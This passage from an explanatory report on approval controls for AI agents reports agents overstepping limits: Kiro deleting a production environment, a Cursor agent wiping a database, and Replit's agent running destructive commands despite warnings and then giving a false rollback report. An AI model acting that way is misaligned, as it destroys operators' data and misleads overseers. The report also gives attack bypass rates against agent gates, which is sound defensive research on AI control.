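| Eisenach and colleagues | The agent | Granting itself permissions | Always |

The GitHub and Netresearch rules prevent the human who requested an action from approving it, which Schrock's check does not do. Schrock defines an approver as a named human, while the other two rules do not address approval by a second agent. L3M's rule instead limits what an agent can ever be permitted to do. An agent that already has permission to make payments can make a bad one without a new grant, so a shop would need a rule about approvals as well as L3M's.

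### What the formal proofs cover

Schrock's ban on self-approval has had more formal checking than GitHub's, Netresearch's or ContextNest's. Schrock modelled the approval process in TLA+, Alloy and Tamarin, which are tools for checking designs mathematically. The designer describes the permitted steps and states a rule, and the tool searches for a sequence of steps that breaks it.

The TLA+ and Alloy models show that, within the modelled system, no initiator approves its own action, nobody uses an approval twice and no action runs without approval. Another Alloy model shows that no person or key can fill two places in a quorum. The Tamarin model covers the whole process, from the signed request through two approvals to execution. All ten of its stated properties hold, including the ban on self-approval.

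Schrock also removed two safeguards from the Tamarin model to confirm that it could detect a failure. When the model had no record of used approvals, the tool found a way to use one twice. When the model had no check on the exact version of the register that lists who has authority, the tool found that an outdated version could pass.

The Tamarin model covers only a quorum of two out of two, assumes that nobody can break the signatures, and does not address collusion. None of the models includes the Approver Directory, where the organisation links names to keys.

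The proofs therefore support the comparison of names, which was already the most reliable part of the rule. Most of the five situations arise elsewhere, when somebody decides which accounts exist, who controls them and where the policy is stored. The August text includes Schrock's safeguard against a directory controlled by the approval company, but the reference software does not yet.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their theorem that no agent grants itself permissions applies to a check in the code that runs, so there is no separate model that could differ from the software. The theorem covers the ledgers that agents can write to and assumes that the agent does not have the "wild" permission. The researchers have proved properties of individual checks but not of the whole system, and they do not claim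 that permitted actions are good ones.

### The case for letting a model approve

A model can review far more requests than a person can, and at any hour. GitHub says a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds. A model's attention also doesn't fade over a long session, as people's seems to. This is one reason Anthropic now has a model answer most of Claude Code's permission prompts.

A reviewing model can also improve a request before it reaches a person. In L3M, the review replaces the usual permission prompt and works as follows:

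1. The reviewer reads the tool's name, the arguments and the agent's stated reason. It judges the call "safe" or "wild" and may suggest a less risky way to do the same work.
2. The agent sees the verdict and can keep the call, switch to another method or withdraw it. A call that the reviewer judged safe runs if the agent keeps it.
3. If the agent wants to keep a call judged wild, it defends the call and the reviewer answers again, by default for one more round.
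4. If they still disagree, a person decides. The person sees the call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict.

For example, if an agent asks to search files with a shell command, the reviewer might point it to a read-only search tool instead, without interrupting a person. The system also fails closed. It treats a call as wild if it cannot reach the reviewer or the reply contains no verdict, and it rejects unresolved calls by default when no person is available.

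### Errors that the agent and the approver share

The same procedure illustrates the main objection to model approvers, which is that two models can make the same mistake. L3M involves a person only when the models disagree. This saves people the most time on requests that both models interpret correctly, but if both misinterpret a request in the same way, the call runs and nobody is alerted.

The two models can share mistakes because of similar training, a document they both read or the agent's own account of its actions. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the agent's stated reason may omit where a value came from or the fact that a permitted request carries private data. A model may also favour work that resembles its own, a tendency known as self-preference. This would matter most when a model reviews code or a payment justification that the same model wrote.

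For this reason, a reviewer's score on an ordinary test can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewing model wrongly approves 5% of the harmful requests in a test that people wrote. An agent's own harmful proposals are a harder sample, because each has already seemed reasonable to one model. If 40% of them come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares, and it approves 90% of those and 5% of the rest, its overall rate of wrong approvals is

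0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

The reviewer would then miss 39% of the agent's harmful proposals, almost eight times the rate in the test. A team can get a better estimate by testing the reviewer on harmful actions that the team's own agent has proposed.

A model is also more likely than a tired person to repeat a mistake. The person may miss one fake invoice and catch the next, but a model that accepts a certain kind may keep accepting it until somebody notices. Every shop that uses the same model as a reviewer has the same weakness.

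Requiring a human approver also makes it clearer who answers for a bad decision. Schrock defines an approver as a named human, which rules out models, and Snowflake's ban on service users has a similar effect. Both designs are for rare and serious actions, where speed matters little and an investigator may later need to ask somebody why they agreed. GitHub's Copilot approvals and the reviews in L3M handle far more routine work, and having a person examine every item would be impractical.

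Eisenach and colleagues rely on the agent's permissions, not the reviewer, to limit what the agent can do when both models are wrong. They call review an additional layer of defence. This is a sensible way to use a model approver. At the shop, a model could approve corrections to delivery notes, which staff can reverse, because the refund agent's permissions already limit the damage.

For a large payment or a permanent deletion, the model can be allowed to reject a request but not to approve it. If it objects, the request stops or goes to a person with the objection attached. If it finds nothing wrong, the request still goes to a person who did not make it. If the model shares the requesting agent's mistake, the shop loses one of its checks, but the payment does not go through without that person's approval. The approver's screen should show the transfer before the model's opinion, since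 Skitka's crews often followed an automated recommendation even when their instruments contradicted it.

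## The controls together in an outage and in a tested system

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. An engineer had been working with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times and Amazon explain the interruption differently, but their accounts overlap enough that we can consider how each control would have applied.

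### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

The Financial Times published its story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that engineers let Kiro make certain changes and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of running programs and settings behind a service. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it.

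Amazon replied that the event was brief and came from user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

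Both sides agree that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer's permissions mattered, but they disagree about whether to blame the tool. Employees also told the newspaper that another agent, Amazon Q Developer, had caused a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

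Amazon's explanation is compatible with excessive agency. In OWASP's terms, an overly broad role counts as excessive permissions, and a destructive change that needs no independent approval counts as excessive autonomy, whoever set up the role and the approval rules. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But a person usually has to look up and type the command, which leaves time for second thoughts, while an agent can act much faster. In another incident, which Resilient Cyber describes, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds.

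### Tracing the deletion through the controls

Suppose that the Financial Times is right about the deletion and that the engineer had asked Kiro to fix a fault in the live service.

With narrow credentials, Kiro would have had its own role without the right to delete production environments, and AWS would have refused the deletion request whatever the agent's reasoning. This assumes that the repair did not require a deletion and that somebody configured the agent's role correctly. The second assumption can fail, since Amazon says a misconfigured role caused the incident. A separate role would still have helped, because Kiro would not have automatically inherited a mistake in the engineer's role.

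A later example from Amazon suggests that an agent can do useful production work with very little power. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for a Kiro team. It has read-only access to AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. In one case it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a night-time alarm, and an engineer then decided what to do. Such limited access works for diagnosis, but an agent that carries out repairs needs some permission to change things.

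A ring check might not have stopped the deletion. The hypervisor in Microsoft's toolkit blocks all agents from administrative actions and allows only those in Ring 1 to take irreversible ones. But a developer could reasonably register "recreate the environment" as the function that undoes "delete the environment". The deletion would then count as reversible, and an agent in Ring 2 could run it. That label would be accurate because the environment can be rebuilt, but customers would have no service until then. The check also needs a separate label for deletion, but if the agent works through a general shell, one label covers every command it types.

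Kiro requests authorisation by default, so an approval gate with one approver may already have existed. Users can choose which actions need no approval, and the public accounts don't establish whether the engineer had turned the prompt off or approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed the deletion. A prompt would probably have stopped it only if the prompt had made clear that the command would take down a live service and the engineer had read it.

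Two-person approval would have held the deletion until a second engineer agreed. That engineer would not have been in the middle of the repair, and would have had good reason to ask why fixing a fault required deleting the whole environment. This protection depends on the second engineer examining the specific command and on Kiro having no other way to run it.

Amazon's new peer review may be weaker than this. Amazon describes it as review "for production access", which could mean that a colleague approves each change or only the engineer's login. If the review covers a two-hour session, an agent working in it could still delete the environment without further approval.

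Making the review mandatory is sensible in either case, because people often skip optional checks. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

A ban on self-approval would have had no effect on its own because, according to the newspaper, the change required no approval. Combined with a two-person rule, the ban would have stopped the engineer from supplying both approvals, as long as Kiro did not act under the engineer's name.

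Narrow credentials therefore had the best chance of preventing the outage, because they do not depend on anyone's attention at the moment of the deletion. Approval of the exact command by a second engineer had the next best chance. It would still have worked with a misconfigured role, as long as that role did not also include the right to bypass approval.

Permission limits and two-person approval would not necessarily have prevented an incident on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon traced it to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change, so limits on the agent's tools and credentials did not apply. A two-person rule would have applied only if it covered every production change, including those made by people. Amazon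 denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

### Replit's deletion, where the facts are clearer

Replit, the company responsible for the July 2025 database deletion at SaaStr, did not contest what had happened. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. SaaStr's team had also never realised that all versions of its app shared one database.

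Separate credentials for a development database would have stopped the deletion from reaching live records. After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code, according to Fortune. Replit now states in its documentation that the project editor continues to use the development database after an app goes live, so later development changes don't directly modify live data.

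The two-person rule fits this case less well than Amazon's because many of Replit's customers build apps alone and have no colleague to give a second approval. For them, the safest default is one that works without another person, such as a separate database.

Operators should also not rely on an agent's own report of the damage. A user who believed the agent's false statement about the rollback might have given up on records that still existed.

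### A system with four separate roles

As far as anyone knows, Replit's agent and Kiro were trying to help. An agent that tries to get around its controls is a harder test of them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026), by an independent researcher in China, describes a system built for this situation and reports how many attacks got through.

The system divides the work among four roles:

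1. A planner drafts an action. It can submit an ordinary shell command or a structured intent, a record with fixed fields for the operation, the full file path and the other inputs.
2. A policy gate applies 17 rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person must approve the action on the spot, and the gate treats silence as refusal.
3. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action. Each approval works once and covers a hash of the exact file that will run.
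4. An auditor regularly reviews the ledger, a log of every decision and execution, and reports anything unresolved.

A structured intent gives the gate the operation and the complete path directly, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. Commands can express the same path or operation in different ways. Windows, for example, can refer to the folder "Program Files" by the short name "PROGRA~1", and a rule that searches commands for the full name will miss the short one. An agent can also delete files by calling Python's file functions instead of the usual delete command.

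Jing assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, perhaps because a prompt injection has taken control of it. The agent can write any command, disguise what a command does, change a file after approval, and forge or reuse an approval. It cannot modify the gate, the rules or the ledger, which are outside the folders it can write to. The threat model excludes collusion between agents and attacks on the software's suppliers.

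The benchmark has 313 cases, which Jing fixed before testing any version of the system:

- 54 legitimate tasks;
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files;
- 122 disguised attacks;
- 31 attempts to change an approved action or misuse an approval;
- 32 faults, such as a missing rule file, to test whether the system fails closed.

No person answered the "ask" verdicts, so Jing counted every such action as executed, as if the agent had approved its own request. This assumption affects all the main results, which therefore show how much protection remains when nothing prevents self-approval.

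### What each part contributed

Five of the disguised attacks could not run on Windows, so the attack rates cover the other 117. The first row of the table has no protection, and each later row adds some.

| Version | Disguised attacks allowed | Altered actions and misused approvals blocked | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | – | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 2 of 27 | 0% |
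| Full four-role system | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0% |
| With a check of the file's exact bytes before it runs | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
| With an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

The simple gate stopped 64 attacks, the rest of the four-role system stopped 15 more, and the sandbox stopped another 27. The last two rows each add a single mechanism, so they are the clearest evidence of what one part does. Checking the file's bytes greatly reduced attacks that swapped a file after approval, and the sandbox greatly reduced attacks that used disguised commands. Neither mechanism made a difference to the other kind of attack.

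The full system added several things to the simple gate at once, including structured intents, auditing and stricter error handling, so Jing can't show which of them stopped the extra 15 attacks. No version merged the roles while keeping the same checks, so the study also doesn't isolate the value of separating duties. It is better evidence for complete mediation, with checks outside the model and a sandbox beneath them.

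The final version still allowed 23.0% of openly dangerous operations, so it was less strict with them than its rate for disguised attacks suggests. Some of these may have been "ask" verdicts that a person would have refused, but that wouldn't help an operator who lets the agent answer its own requests.

Jing also tested whether instructions alone would be enough. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then judged 150 of the cases five times each. Across the three models, 78.1% of dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised attacks got through.

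In these figures, Jing counted an action as executed even when the model followed its instructions and asked for approval, which is harsh on the models. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval on about a third of all calls and never refused outright, so its score was 100%. The figures fairly describe an agent that nobody supervises, but they don't show that the models would have run all those actions without asking. The models' inconsistency is harder to explain away. When a model judged the same case five times at the setting that should minimise randomness, its answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

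### Lost work and delay

The final system refused 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. Jing's first figure was 20.4%, but five of the refusals in that figure came from a simulation that wrongly classified reading as writing. With only 54 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%.

The gate's rules caused none of these refusals. They let the agent write to its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox let it write only to the session's working folder. An operator could avoid some of the lost work by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries. In the Kiro case, however, a mismatch would have helped, because a second boundary narrower than the misconfigured role would have stopped the deletion.

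The software checks add little delay if somebody maintains the ledger. A check took 4 to 6 milliseconds with an empty ledger. With 50,000 entries, finding a new approval took about 164 milliseconds, because the program read the whole file. Jing changed the program to read from the end, and the time fell to 0.83 milliseconds. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries within a month or two.

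These times don't include waiting for a person, which would usually be the longest delay. The three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The gate itself adds no token charges because it doesn't use a language model.

### Defects, and the limits of the 7.7% figure

Testing exposed four defects that design review had not found. In one early version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, and two of seven attacks that swapped the file deleted a decoy. In another version, an agent could use an approval twice. An undefined variable in the code also made the system refuse all requests of two kinds, which looked like strictness until Jing found the error.

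The fourth defect was that the ledger lost records when several programs wrote to it at once. With two programs, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. An investigator using this ledger could have wrongly concluded that an agent had never taken an action because the record was missing. A file lock fixed the defect but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The rates are close, but the simulation had predicted that five other attacks would succeed. One of the real successes deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. A further test gave strong evidence that the sandbox helps. Turning it off let through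 45 of 88 attacks that it had blocked, and no attack succeeded only with it on.

Everything ran on one Windows computer, and Jing built both the system and the attacks. Jing also revised the system after the benchmark exposed its defects, so it may do worse against attacks written by somebody else.

The results apply only partly to an outage like Amazon's. Jing's sandbox limits changes to files on a computer, but an agent deletes a cloud environment by sending a request to the provider. A limit on local files doesn't stop that request if the agent can reach the provider and has a valid credential. The provider's own permission check has to stop it instead.

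### Which controls answer which failures

Jing's attacker is a manipulated agent, but operators, the people whose accounts run the agents, also face honest mistakes, thieves and dishonest staff. The table compares the controls against four failures.

| Control | Honest error by the agent | Prompt injection | Stolen operator account | Collusion between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools and credentials | Stop errors outside the permitted task | Stop harmful actions outside the permitted task | Help only if the operator's own account is also narrow | Limit the damage if the conspirators cannot change permissions |
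| Ring check | Stops actions above the agent's ring, if the labels are right | The same, but a good record can give the agent a powerful ring | No help if the thief acts without the agent | No help if a conspirator can change the labels or scores |
| One approval | Helps if the approver understands the consequence | Helps if the request reveals the attack | No help if the thief controls the approver's account | No help if the approver takes part |
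| Two approvals | Catch more errors, but the approvers may share a mistake | Catch more if the approvers check separate evidence | Stop the thief unless the second approver is careless or also compromised | No help if both approvers take part |
| Ban on self-approval | Brings in another reviewer | Stops the agent from approving its own harmful action | Stops the thief from using one account for both steps | No help, because the conspirators are different people |

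Narrow permissions are the only control in the table that can limit all four failures, but they never prevent misuse of a permission the task needs. Approvals add the most protection in those cases.

A thief with the operator's password can bypass the agent and log in to the payment system directly, so the payment system itself must require the second approval.

Collusion is the hardest failure to prevent. Adding approvers and choosing them at random make it harder to arrange. A fixed ceiling on payments also helps, but only if someone outside the colluding group controls it. Otherwise the group can approve a higher ceiling first.

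### The Agent Control Standard

Rules can block an action only if software checks them before the action runs. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to make agent platforms do this in a common way. It became public in May 2026, and OWASP announced in September that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation.

The Agent Control Standard relies on hooks, which are points where the agent's platform pauses and calls another program before continuing. At launch, the standard included hooks for when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to acting, stores a memory, runs code or calls a sub-agent.

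Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a production environment:

1. The platform pauses the call and sends the details to a separate program, which the standard calls a Guardian Agent.
2. The guardian applies the organisation's rules to the tool, its arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier steps.
3. It replies that the platform should allow, deny or modify the call.
4. The platform carries out that decision.

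Fogel (2026) writes in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that the guardian can also ask about an action or defer it. An organisation could connect an approval gate here. Fogel works for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors.

Resilient Cyber reports that Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other major coding agents had already adopted hooks independently. But a company that uses three of these tools may have to write the same rule three times. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to let rules work across agent frameworks. It also defines a common log format and a live inventory of each agent's models and tools, although Fogel explains that only a small core of the standard is mandatory.

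The standard specifies when to consult the rules, but the organisation still has to write good ones. A guardian that allows every deletion would comply with the standard but would not prevent the Kiro outage. The operator must also decide whether the guardian follows fixed rules or uses a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the agent.

Hooks also cover only actions that pass through the platform. An engineer who deletes the environment by hand, or a thief who logs in directly, does not trigger them. Amazon's argument about manual actions illustrates this limit. The cloud provider's permissions apply to both people and agents, so an organisation needs them as well as hooks.

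The first public version of the Agent Control Standard, 0.1.0, was an early release. According to the roadmap in a copy of its repository, support for denying and modifying actions is planned for version 3 in two widely used protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to each other). A platform can still block calls through its own hooks, but an operator should test that a "deny" reply stops the action before relying on it.

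Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a separate project with almost the same name and the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. It defines eight points, from startup to shutdown, at which software can check an agent, and four verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate. It also specifies that checks fail closed. A rule written for one specification will not necessarily work with the other, so a buyer who sees "ACS support" in a product description should ask which one the seller means.
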